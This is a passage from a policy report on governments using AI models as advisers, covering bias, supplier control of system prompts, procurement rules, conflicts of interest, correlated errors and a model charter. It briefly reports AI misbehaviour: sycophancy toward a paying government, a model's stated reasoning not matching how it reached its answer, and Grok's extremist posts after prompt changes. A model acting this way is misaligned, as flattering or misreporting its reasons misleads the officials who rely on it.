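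These experiments tested models instructed to persuade, not models that merely lean one way. A 2024 study by Potter and others is closer to the second case, and Lucau and Voicu cite it as showing that exposure to biased models changes voters' opinions. An ordinary slant would probably have a smaller effect than deliberate persuasion, but users would also have less reason to be on guard.

All the participants in these studies were members of the public. Policymakers might be harder to persuade, because they often know the subject, have staff who disagree with one another and must defend their party's position. The Danish councillors who misread figures about private schools were hard to persuade. But ministers are new to many subjects, and the Brazilian mayors responded to research on an uncontroversial policy. AI is therefore probably most persuasive to policymakers on subjects where they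 have no settled view, which are also the subjects where they most need advice.

### Can a model argue the other side?

Defenders of AI advisers can reply that a model will state its assumptions or argue the opposite case whenever a user asks. There is good evidence that asking helps. In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, people found answers less biased and of higher quality when models were told to be neutral. One of Google's models, for instance, gave strong arguments on both sides of the death penalty. Several models also scored highly on Anthropic's test, which shows that they can argue for either party with similar care. A human adviser might resent arguing against a favourite policy, or do it badly.

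Models don't always present opposing views unless asked to. In Anthropic's test, Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged them in 46% of replies, more often than any other model tested. Some prompts requested a persuasive essay for one side, so 100% would not have been the right target. But an official who asks for "the evidence for" a policy may get only supporting evidence and mistake it for a balanced review.

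Equal effort doesn't guarantee equal accuracy either. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, point out that chatbots' facts were less reliable, especially in support of right-wing positions. A minister who asks for arguments on both sides could therefore receive two fluent essays and reject a good policy because the essay supporting it had more errors. Hall also warns that a neutral tone can favour the status quo and that some questions have a correct answer.

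Asking a model to list its assumptions is useful, but Törnberg and Schimmel caution that a model's account of its reasoning can differ from the computation that produced the answer, so the listed assumptions may not be the ones that mattered. It is safer to change an assumption and see whether the conclusion changes, as the Operations Research Society told human analysts to do in its 1971 guidelines. For the speed limit, an official could request the brief with and without the six weaker studies, and an AI model can produce the second version in minutes. The minister would then see that the decision depends on how much to trust those studies.

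## Who controls an AI adviser and who answers for it

An official may test a model carefully for slant and then, a month later, be using a different model without knowing it. When Nixon dismissed his science committee, and when Robert F. Kennedy Jr. replaced the vaccine advisers, the people who lost their posts could complain in public. When a model is replaced, there is no dismissed adviser to alert the public, so somebody else has to notice the change.

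### Replacing an adviser without a dismissal

A government that dislikes an AI adviser's answers can change the supplier, the version of the model or the system prompt.

A change of supplier is usually visible, because it involves contracts and a company that has lost business, but a change of model version is harder to see. Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh* describes the US government's break with Anthropic in early 2026 as "very public". Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, found that the main US government website did not list which models or versions OpenAI and xAI were supplying.

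The system prompt is the easiest part of an AI system to change. A few new sentences take effect at once, and the product keeps its name. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, directing Grok to give a particular response on a political topic. The company then began publishing Grok's prompts.

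That July xAI itself changed the prompt several times. One version told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and xAI withdrew that line after Grok posted praise of Hitler. The New York Times put the same political questions to Grok under successive versions of the prompt and reported that by 11 July the answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions and to the left on about a third. An owner can therefore shift the political slant of a model's answers in days, though not very precisely.

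People noticed the May change within hours because Grok's replies were public and absurdly off topic. A prompt that made a department's private briefs slightly more favorable to its minister's policies could go unnoticed for much longer.

New federal contracts give agencies some protection. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) describes a clause written by the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for much of the US government. The clause requires suppliers to tell the government within seven days about changes that materially increase bias, weaken safeguards, or make answers worse or less truthful. But suppliers don't have to tell the public, and the duty doesn't apply when an agency rewrites the AI's instructions itself.

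The same clause lets the government suspend a model "at any time". The June draft had allowed suspension only until the supplier fixed the performance problems. The final wording comes close to letting the government dismiss an adviser without giving a reason.

### When a government defines neutrality

President Trump's executive order *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025) set two conditions for the language models that federal agencies buy. The first, "truth-seeking", requires accurate answers that acknowledge uncertainty. The second, "ideological neutrality", rules out models that favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). Developers must not intentionally build in partisan judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

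The case for the order is better than its title suggests. It set terms only for the government's own purchases. The order's examples included an image model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Most models do lean left on political questionnaires. MeriTalk reported that David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, also argued that DEI in models could cause "algorithmic discrimination".

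The order also lets suppliers meet the second condition by disclosing a model's system prompt or other documents that reveal its ideological judgements. This is a good rule against what Pielke calls stealth advocacy.

The order's weakness is that it names only one side's ideas as examples of bias. It lists "unconscious bias" and "systemic racism" among the concepts that distort AI, although researchers study both. If an official asked whether employers discriminate by race, a truthful answer would describe experiments in which researchers sent employers matching applications under different names. A supplier worried about its contract might prefer a model that played those experiments down, so the second condition could undermine the first. A later president could keep the method and name different dogmas. By contrast, the 1972 law on advisory committees requires balance without naming any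 view as wrong.

The guidance that followed was milder. Vought (2025), in *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, repeated the neutrality condition but left out "such as DEI". Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) described it as more like the government's usual treatment of high-risk contracts. Agencies must ask suppliers for basic documents and a way to report biased answers. They can choose whether to ask for the most useful disclosures, which are system prompts and the results of bias tests. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

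Hickok's main criticism is that suppliers test their own models. Agencies have to amend existing contracts only where practicable, and users' complaints usually go to the supplier. Hickok's organisation, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had joined others in warning the budget office that Grok's claims about South Africa and the Holocaust violated the order, but the government kept expanding its use of Grok.

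This is good evidence that enforcement was weak, but weaker evidence of political favouritism, because Hickok doesn't describe any other supplier losing a contract over bias. Grok 4 did well on Anthropic's test of even-handedness, so a model can pass a standard test and still produce appalling answers under a different prompt.

Palantir, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the companies that objected to GSA's draft clause, according to *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026). The final version, issued in late September 2026, mostly dropped the phrase "unbiased AI principles" and the ban on partisan judgements. It instead requires suppliers to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models prioritise accuracy and objectivity. Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, welcomed the change and thought it reflected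 how unworkable the requirement was (Will, 2026, *'Hallelujah'*).

The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that meant and that people could read it very differently. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology called the final clause a better balance, but thought an official could still use it to try to "force the hand of a vendor".

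The clause took effect on 19 October. GSA planned to add it to its main supplier contracts in November, with formal rulemaking to follow, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026).

### Suppliers with a stake in the advice

Kennedy's pesticide panel in 1963 heard evidence from chemical companies but gave them no seats on the panel. By contrast, a government that asks an AI adviser about AI policy is consulting a system built by a company that the policy would affect.

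In July 2026 Anthropic tied a $21.6 billion investment in Australia to certainty about copyright law, according to Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026). An Australian official who asked Anthropic's model, Claude, how to reform copyright would be consulting the product of a company with a great deal to gain from the answer. Claude's answer would not necessarily favour Anthropic, but asking a rival company's model is a weaker check than it seems, because most large AI developers want similar things from copyright law.

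People also move between governments and suppliers. Matt Clifford wrote Britain's AI action plan, advised the prime minister on AI and chaired the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on high-risk research. On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that he would lead its work with governments outside North America. *UK research agency chair to step down amid concerns over Anthropic role* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that he planned to stay at ARIA and that Anthropic said the two roles would not conflict.

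Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. In her letter, published as the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest". She asked what assessment the government had made, how it would protect commercially valuable information, and whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal to solve.

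Clifford resigned as ARIA's chair on 6 September so that his new job would not distract from its work. The Guardian reported that MPs had forced him out, but he presented the resignation as his own decision (Stan, 2026, *Matt Clifford quits ARIA*).

The science minister, Chris McDonald, replied to Onwurah on 18 September. Officials had known about the job since 31 July, he said, and had agreed safeguards in August (McDonald, 2026). Clifford was to stay out of decisions that could benefit Anthropic and not use ARIA's information to help the company. Clifford would remain chair until 6 November under stricter terms, including a ban on new partnerships between ARIA and Anthropic. McDonald had also asked officials to consider strengthening the department's conflict-of-interest process. He did not directly answer the question about when recusal is not enough.

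ARIA funds research and does not advise on AI policy, so this case is evidence about conflict-of-interest rules, not AI advice. The rules worked reasonably well once outsiders knew about the job. People could link the conflict to a named person and a date, and an MP could ask a minister about it.

Recusal is harder to apply to a model than to a human adviser. An official can keep Clifford out of a meeting about Anthropic, but an AI developer's interests extend to energy, employment, copyright, defence and tax. Someone using the developer's model to prepare a brief on electricity prices would have to recognise that the developer buys a lot of electricity.

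### Who takes the blame

Human advisers can lose their reputations for giving bad advice, and they can object when policymakers misquote them, as Wolfgang Panofsky did over missile defence. An AI model can't resign, correct a policymaker who quotes half its answer, or give a reliable account of its own reasons.

The supplier's staff could explain to an inquiry into AI advice to ministers how they trained and instructed the model, but they might decline to attend. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both declined to attend an Australian Senate hearing on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic, OpenAI will not attend Australian senate AI hearing on October 1* (2026), though that hearing wasn't about advice to ministers.

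Fourie and colleagues want a named person to answer for each decision that a model contributes to, with no way to pass that responsibility to the model. In principle, ministers already answer for their decisions. That was also true during Covid, but saying they were "following the science" helped to hide the fact that they had made the decisions themselves. Saying "the AI said so" could hide ministers' decisions in the same way.

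Britain has already faced this question with much simpler software. In 2020 England cancelled its school exams, and the exam regulator used an algorithm to adjust the grades teachers had predicted. The algorithm lowered almost 40% of A-level grades, and after protests the government abandoned its results. Boris Johnson told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their grades. But ministers had told the regulator to keep the spread of grades similar to previous years', which is largely why the algorithm lowered so many. The regulator's head resigned and the education department's top official lost his job, while the education secretary stayed in office for another year.

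The excuse may not have been what saved the education secretary, and it may work less well when the adviser is a chatbot. Ulf Kristersson drew criticism just for consulting ChatGPT. For now, a politician who admits to following an AI system's advice may attract more blame than one who doesn't. That could change as AI systems gain a reputation for being right.

### Ten offices, one model

A mistake by one human adviser usually affects one office. If many offices use the same AI model, the same mistake can appear in all of them, which is called *correlated error*.

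Suppose ten offices ask whether a policy will work, and each has a 10% chance of getting the wrong answer. In the middle row of the table, half of that risk comes from a flaw they all share, and the other half arises independently in each office.

| Source of the answers | Average number wrong | Chance that at least one is wrong | Chance that most are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten independent advisers | 1 | 65% | 0.015% |
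| Ten advisers who share half the risk | 1 | 45% | 5% |
| One model giving all ten the same answer | 1 | 10% | 10% |

If ten independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) that at least one is wrong, but only about a 1 in 6,800 chance that six or more are. A single model with the same accuracy has a 1 in 10 chance of being wrong.

A single shared model is no less accurate on average, but it does the most damage when offices rely on one another to catch mistakes. Independent advisers to the Treasury and the health department will probably disagree when one of them is wrong, and somebody will look into it. If both departments use the same model, the cabinet learns almost nothing more from their agreement than it would from one answer.

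Human advisers are not fully independent either. In March 2020 Britain's modellers came from several universities but relied on much of the same out-of-date data. And ten offices using one model will not always get the same answer, since they will word their questions differently and supply different documents. Both cases are probably near the middle row, where half the risk is shared. That is still worrying, because it raises the chance that most advisers are wrong from almost nothing to 5%.

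Buying AI models from several suppliers protects against errors less than it should, because different models often make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies.

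### The case that the record does not transfer

Someone could accept all this and still think the history of human advisers is a poor guide to AI. Unlike Lee DuBridge, an AI adviser has no job to protect. Officials can get a second opinion from an AI for pennies, without waiting months for another committee to convene. They can log every answer. They can also ask the same question again with one fact changed, which nobody can do with Richard Southwood's working party. If the old failures came from ambition, a shortage of second opinions and poor records, AI might avoid most of them.

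The point about careers applies to the model but not to its supplier. Hickok reports that xAI agreed to provide Grok for 18 months at 42 cents per agency, and that OpenAI charged $1. Companies that charge so little presumably hope for larger contracts later, which gives them a reason to please the government. They have another reason because the government can suspend a model at any time. The pressure that silenced DuBridge could therefore affect an AI adviser through the company that trains it, though sycophancy can also appear without that pressure.

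Over a career, an adviser also learns which officials are really making a decision and what they think. The Institute for Government thinks a language model would have limited insight into such unspoken power dynamics in Whitehall. A model would therefore be less likely to play office politics, but also less able to get good advice adopted, which Angela McLean considered most of the job.

An official who asks an AI adviser for the opposite case can learn a lot in a few minutes. But the same ease lets officials keep asking until they get an answer they like. Nixon disliked both his reviews of the supersonic transport, but he couldn't quickly get more. If a model supports a proposal in one answer out of five, a minister who asks ten times has an 89% chance of getting at least one supportive answer, and can show the cabinet only that one.

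Logging is the strongest of the three points. No record could settle what an official had told Southwood about public spending, but a journalist could request Peter Kyle's ChatGPT conversations. Investigators can also put the same question to the model again, which no archive of human advice allows. A single rerun proves little because the output varies by chance, so they might need a hundred to show how often the model gives that advice.

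This works only if someone has kept the question, the system prompt, the retrieved documents and access to the same version of the model. Governments often don't control that access, because suppliers retire old versions. An inquiry that opens three years after a decision, as inquiries often do, might have the minister's question and the model's answer but no working copy of the model.

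## Mandate, transparency and accountability: what the record supports for AI advisers

An inquiry can repeat a past question to the AI model that answered it only if someone arranged years earlier to keep that model. Most other safeguards for an AI adviser must also be in place before anything goes wrong, so governments have to choose them based largely on evidence about human advisers.

That evidence strongly supports a design when several cases lead to the same conclusion and the mechanism would also work in software. Support is mixed when the cases conflict or the mechanism would only partly work in software, and weak when hardly anyone has tried the design or it seems unlikely to work for AI.

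### Mandate

The evidence for a written remit is strong. Beckler thought committees with well-defined mandates seemed more effective than those with diffuse ones. Britain's Migration Advisory Committee kept its legitimacy while answering only specific questions. A judge could assess the new US vaccine committee because its charter listed the expertise its members needed. An AI adviser's remit would state whom it serves, which subjects it covers and what it must not do, such as recommend how to vote. A remit is very easy to write, but whoever writes it can also rewrite it, as the US health department did after losing in court, so changes should need approval from someone other than the adviser's main user.

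Advisers should also state their assumptions. In the missile-defence dispute, nobody told senators how much depended on the assumption of 500 Soviet missiles. An AI adviser can redo its analysis with each assumption changed and report which changes alter the conclusion. This could also expose trade-offs that officials miss. According to the Institute for Government, ministers usually bring out the trade-offs by questioning officials about how they reached a recommendation, but an AI draft can favour some political principles over others without the official noticing.

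The record strongly supports stating assumptions, but the evidence for setting out several options is mixed. The Office of Technology Assessment set out several options and won defenders in both parties, but its bipartisan board may have done more to win them. Someone also has to choose which options to include, and busy ministers may not read a long brief.

The evidence conflicts on whether advisers should raise questions nobody asked. The President's Science Advisory Committee wrote its broad 1960s pollution report on its own initiative. Beckler thought advisers should be free to start such studies if the decision-maker consents. But the Office of Technology Assessment's board disliked it when the director listed subjects Congress hadn't requested.

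An AI adviser could end each brief with a few questions the policymaker didn't ask. When busy scientists take up a subject unprompted, their effort shows that they think it is important. A model's list gives no such signal, because a model can produce endless questions with almost no effort. Limiting the list to three questions per brief would help. The record's support for this proposal is mixed.

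The Congressional Budget Office survived because it had a fixed place in procedure, so Congress needed its estimates. A legislature could similarly forbid a committee to vote until it has received the AI adviser's brief. But this would also give people more reason to capture the adviser. Robert F. Kennedy Jr.'s appointees inherited the vaccine committee's legal powers, and replacing a model is easier than replacing the committee's 17 members. The record gives mixed support for a fixed place, which seems to keep an adviser in use but doesn't keep the advice honest. Requiring a written reply to the advice, as the US defence secretary did for the Defense Science Board, is safer because it gives the advice no legal force.

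The record gives mixed support for overseeing an AI adviser through a board with equal numbers from both parties. Such a board helped the Office of Technology Assessment recover after it had seemed to belong to one senator, but didn't prevent the office's closure. For an AI adviser, the board would approve the supplier, the system prompt and the documents that the system searches. It could easily deadlock, so the existing arrangements should stay in force until both parties agree to a change. The two parties might also agree to avoid subjects that embarrass them both, which is a harder problem to solve. The design suits a legislature better than a government department, where the opposition has no say.

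### What to publish, and when

Decision-makers have a good reason to want private advice. Beckler argued that they will stop consulting outsiders who might use confidential information to oppose them in public. But secrecy also let Nixon's officials misrepresent the advice on the supersonic transport, and it kept outside scientists from checking the first advice on Covid.

Much of the case for privacy disappears when the adviser is software, because a model doesn't have to worry about its career or threats to its family. The user's privacy still matters. A minister who expects to see a question in the newspaper may not ask what a basic term means, or request the best case against the government's own policy. Those are two of the most useful things to ask a chatbot. Officials might also move their real questions to a private chatbot that nobody logs.

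A government should therefore publish different items at different times. It can release the system prompt, model version and list of sources on the day the adviser starts work, because these are like terms of appointment and reveal little about any minister's thinking. The record strongly supports this. The main risk is that people who know which documents the system searches can try to plant favourable ones.

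Politicians' private questions to an AI adviser, and its answers, need not be published until after the decision. The record gives mixed support for publishing them at all, because it contains few precedents beyond the release of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT conversations. But any analysis that politicians rely on in public should be published before they decide, unlike the Garwin Report on the supersonic transport, which appeared months after Congress had voted.

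*Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment* (2026) proposes that institutions attach to what they produce a standard, machine-readable record of where the contents came from. It argues that this system should be shared public infrastructure rather than a company's product. That seems right for AI advice, because otherwise the supplier might control the evidence of its own mistakes.

Governments would first have to know when their staff use AI. Thomas (2026) reported in *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* that Britain's defence ministry leaves individual staff to verify what AI produces.

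A draft US contract clause of June 2026 would have required models to summarise their reasoning in a form that auditors could check (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026, *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements*). But a model's written reasoning isn't a reliable record of its reasons, because it may not match the computation that produced the answer.

### Accountability

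A named official should sign each AI-assisted brief and answer for its accuracy. British ministers hid their own choices behind "following the science", and a signature would make it harder to hide behind a model. But the official who signs could also become a scapegoat. After the 2020 exam algorithm failed, officials lost their posts but the minister didn't. The rule should therefore require two named people, an official who answers for the brief and a politician who answers for the decision. The record gives this rule mixed support, because ministers were already responsible in principle and still shifted the blame.

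The record strongly supports requiring notice of model changes. Medical groups could challenge the replacement of the vaccine advisers because they could see it. The June draft of the US clause required 30 days' notice before a supplier replaced a model. Law Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, points out that the final clause combines notice with access to the new model and tests run by the buyer. This is much more useful than notice alone, because the buyer can put old questions to the new model and see whether the advice has changed. It does cause some delay, which could be a problem if the new version fixes a security flaw. Agencies should also have to announce changes they make themselves.

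A public error log would give outsiders somewhere to report errors and let everyone see which kinds recur. The evidence for it is mixed. Outsiders found many of the false citations in recent government reports, and the UN climate panel adopted a procedure for correcting errors after its mistake about Himalayan glaciers, but nobody has shown that the procedure restored trust. A log would also give opponents errors to use in their attacks, and a department that checks carefully would look worse than one that doesn't because it would record more errors.

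*Conflict-of-interest rules for suppliers.* Kennedy's pesticide panel gave chemical companies no seats and produced a stronger report than a National Academy of Sciences committee whose members had ties to industry. Beckler describes a US standard under which advisers disclose their main employer, relevant positions and contracts, and any other source of income or interest above $1,000. Officials can waive conflict rules when an interest is too small to matter.

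AI suppliers could similarly disclose their investments, large customers and lobbying on the subject of a brief. Requiring a supplier to withdraw is less practical because a large AI company has such broad interests. Support for disclosure is strong, while support for withdrawal is mixed.

Support for using a second model to check an AI adviser is weak, because models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Support for a human dissenter is mixed. An expert reviewer questioned the glacier claim, but the authors kept it, so a dissenter needs a guaranteed place in the brief. Beckler wanted advisory bodies to give people with unusual views a fair hearing and then test those views against theory and data.

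The human dissenter is probably the most expensive of these safeguards and may become harder to find. The Institute for Government warns that officials have usually built their expertise by gathering and summarising evidence, work that AI now does. It suggests reserving some of these tasks for junior staff.

The record provides only weak support for testing AI advisers before use with tests agreed by both parties, mainly because nobody could test a human committee this way. The Operations Research Society judged the missile-defence experts after everyone knew whom the verdict would help. With an AI adviser, both parties can agree on the questions and the pass mark before they see any answers.

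Pullin and colleagues explain that the June draft of the US clause instead let the government run unannounced bias tests and required it to reveal its methods only if it cited bias as grounds for acting against the supplier. Secrecy stops a supplier from training its model to pass, but it also lets a government choose whichever test gives the result it wants. If both political parties help write the questions and keep them from the supplier, they avoid both problems. Agreeing on what counts as a fair answer would still be difficult.

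*Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI* (2026) argues that institutions for AI agents shouldn't simply reproduce human arrangements with AI in the human roles, an objection that applies to every design here. It proposes giving the same group of AI research agents two sets of publishing rules, one copied from human science and one designed for machines, and comparing the results. The objection is fair, and governments could act on it cheaply by preparing the same brief with and without a rule, such as the limit on unasked questions, and asking its users which version helped more.

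### What current rules leave out

Several existing sets of rules cover parts of this list. The CRAFT principles (control, rigour, accountability, fairness and transparency), published by Fourie and colleagues in 2026, are written specifically for policymaking. Under these principles, policymakers should choose a model deliberately instead of accepting a supplier's defaults, stay able to work without it, check its output against original sources, and look for groups and viewpoints it under-represents. They should disclose more when a model contributes to the substance of a policy than when it only improves the wording.

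Fourie and colleagues follow their own advice by listing what a language model did for their document, including the first draft of a summary table. But the disclosure doesn't name the model or its version, so a reader couldn't repeat the work. Their principles don't require either detail.

The UK Government's *Artificial Intelligence Playbook* (2025) requires central departments to publish information about the algorithmic tools they use in decision-making. This requirement may not cover a tool that only drafts advice. The playbook also states that AI systems "currently lack reasoning", which poorly describes the systems officials can use in late 2026.

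In a written answer to Parliament, a minister describes separate guidance on using AI to draft submissions to ministers (Murray, 2026, *Ministers*). Officials must read the draft for accuracy and relevance and check that all its sources are verified. A draft page from the same collection, AI Knowledge Hub's *Using AI ethically and sustainably*, tells staff to let people know when they have used AI. These rules are sensible but rely on officials who may be using AI to save time. Officials also face pressure to use it more. The AI minister ordered changes to guidance that had urged staff to limit their use (Koopman, 2026, *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*).

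*Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House budget office, sets the strictest American rules. For "high-impact" uses, agencies must test the system beforehand, have someone who didn't develop it review an impact assessment, and get a signature from the person who accepts the risk. A use is high-impact only if the AI's output is "a principal basis" for a decision with significant effects, so agencies have some reason to describe an AI adviser as one input among many. The memo also covers only the executive branch. A regulator that based a decision about a hazardous chemical mainly on an AI system would presumably have to follow the rules, but a congressional committee could consult the same system about the chemical without following them.

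| Rules | Main protections | What they omit |
|---|---|---|
| CRAFT principles (Fourie and colleagues) | A named person for each decision, checks against sources, disclosure | Remit, unasked questions, suppliers' interests, tests before use, balance between parties |
| British playbook's ten principles (UK Government) | Human control, testing, public records of decision-making tools | Policy options, unasked questions, suppliers' interests, balance between parties |
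| British guidance for staff (AI Knowledge Hub) | Staff check AI output and disclose its use | A public error log (staff report errors in in-house tools to the developers) |
| US memo of April 2025 (OMB) | Tests, independent review and a signature for high-impact uses | Advice that is only one input, and all advice to Congress |
| US memo of December 2025 (Vought) | Neutrality terms, a way for users to report violations | Any duty to publish; agencies may choose whether to request system prompts and bias tests |
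| Final US contract clause (Will) | Notice of changes that make answers worse | Notice to the public, and notice of changes an agency makes itself |

None of these rules gives an opposition party a say in how the adviser works. That is understandable for government departments, but it makes the rules a poor model for a legislature.

Good rules also need someone who can enforce them. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) advises governments to specify what gives each recommendation legal or financial force, such as a statute or contract term, and who is entitled to use it. The paper suggests this as the next step for North Carolina, whose AI roadmap gives each of its 25 recommendations an owner and a deadline.

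### A charter for an AI adviser on a pesticide ban

Suppose a legislative committee with members from two parties is considering whether to ban an insecticide that may harm farm workers. (The case and its figures are invented.) A one-page charter for its AI adviser might read:

1. *Client.* The adviser serves the whole committee. Any member may ask it about the insecticide or the bill.
2. *Content.* Its brief compares at least three options, including no change. It states the assumptions behind each option, shows which ones affect the ranking, and makes no recommendation.
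3. *Unasked questions.* The brief ends with up to three questions that no member asked.
4. *Procedure.* The committee may not vote until the brief has been public for seven days. Within 30 days of the vote, the majority and the minority each publish a reply to it.
5. *Board.* Two members from each party approve the supplier, system prompt, sources and tests. Any change needs a vote from each party. Without agreement, the current arrangements continue.
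6. *Tests.* Each party writes 20 test questions and keeps them from the supplier. The board sets the pass mark before anyone sees an answer.
7. *Responsibility.* The committee's staff director signs the brief and answers for its accuracy. Members answer for their votes.
8. *Dissent.* A toxicologist chosen by the board adds two pages, which nobody else may edit.
9. *Supplier.* The supplier discloses any investments in, large contracts with or lobbying for pesticide makers and farm groups.
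10. *Changes.* The supplier gives 30 days' notice of a new model and keeps the old one available for ten years. Staff repeat the tests on the new model and publish the differences.
11. *Errors.* Anyone may report an error. Staff publish the report and their answer within ten days.
12. *Enforcement.* Any member may block a vote that breaks rule 4. The committee may withhold payment if the supplier breaks rule 9 or 10.

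The first rule avoids a weakness of the Office of Technology Assessment, which ordinary members couldn't ask for a study.

The brief might centre on a table like the one below. In this example, the insecticide, if harmful, does 100 million worth of harm a year. A ban would prevent all the harm and cost farmers 10 million a year. Restricting where farmers spray would prevent 60% of the harm and cost them 2 million. Each figure in the table is the cost to farmers plus the expected harm that remains.

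| Option | Yearly cost if the chance of harm is 5% | Yearly cost if it is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5 million | 25 million |
| Restrict spraying | 4 million | 12 million |
| Ban | 10 million | 10 million |

The 25% estimate includes two disputed studies that the 5% estimate leaves out. Restricting spraying is cheapest if the chance of harm is between about 3% and 20%, and a ban is cheapest above 20%. A member who thinks the harm would cost twice as much should prefer a ban once the chance is above 10%.

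Members would therefore learn that their choice depends mainly on two studies and on how much they value farm workers' health. The toxicologist would probably spend both pages on the studies. The brief's unasked questions might include what farmers would spray instead, because the substitute could be more dangerous.

The public could inspect almost everything eventually:

| Item | When the committee gets it | When the public gets it |
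|---|---|---|
| System prompt, model version, sources and supplier's disclosures | Before anyone asks a question | The same day |
| Test results | Before the board approves the model | The same day |
| Test questions | Only the board sees them in advance | When the board replaces them |
| Brief and toxicologist's dissent | At least seven days before the vote | The same day |
| Members' own questions and the answers | Immediately, but only the member who asked | 30 days after the vote, without names |
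| Error reports and staff's answers | Within ten days | The same day |

A journalist could later check whether somebody had asked the same question ten times to get an answer they liked. A scientist could ask the archived model the committee's questions with the two studies removed. Leaving out names would protect a member who asked something naive, although people might guess who it was in a small committee.

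The charter would take some of the committee's time and money. The toxicologist's two pages might well cost more than everything the model produced, and seven days is a long time in an emergency. Legislatures can usually change their own procedures, so a majority could also suspend the rule and vote without a brief. But it would have to do so openly, and the minority could ask what it didn't want people to read.
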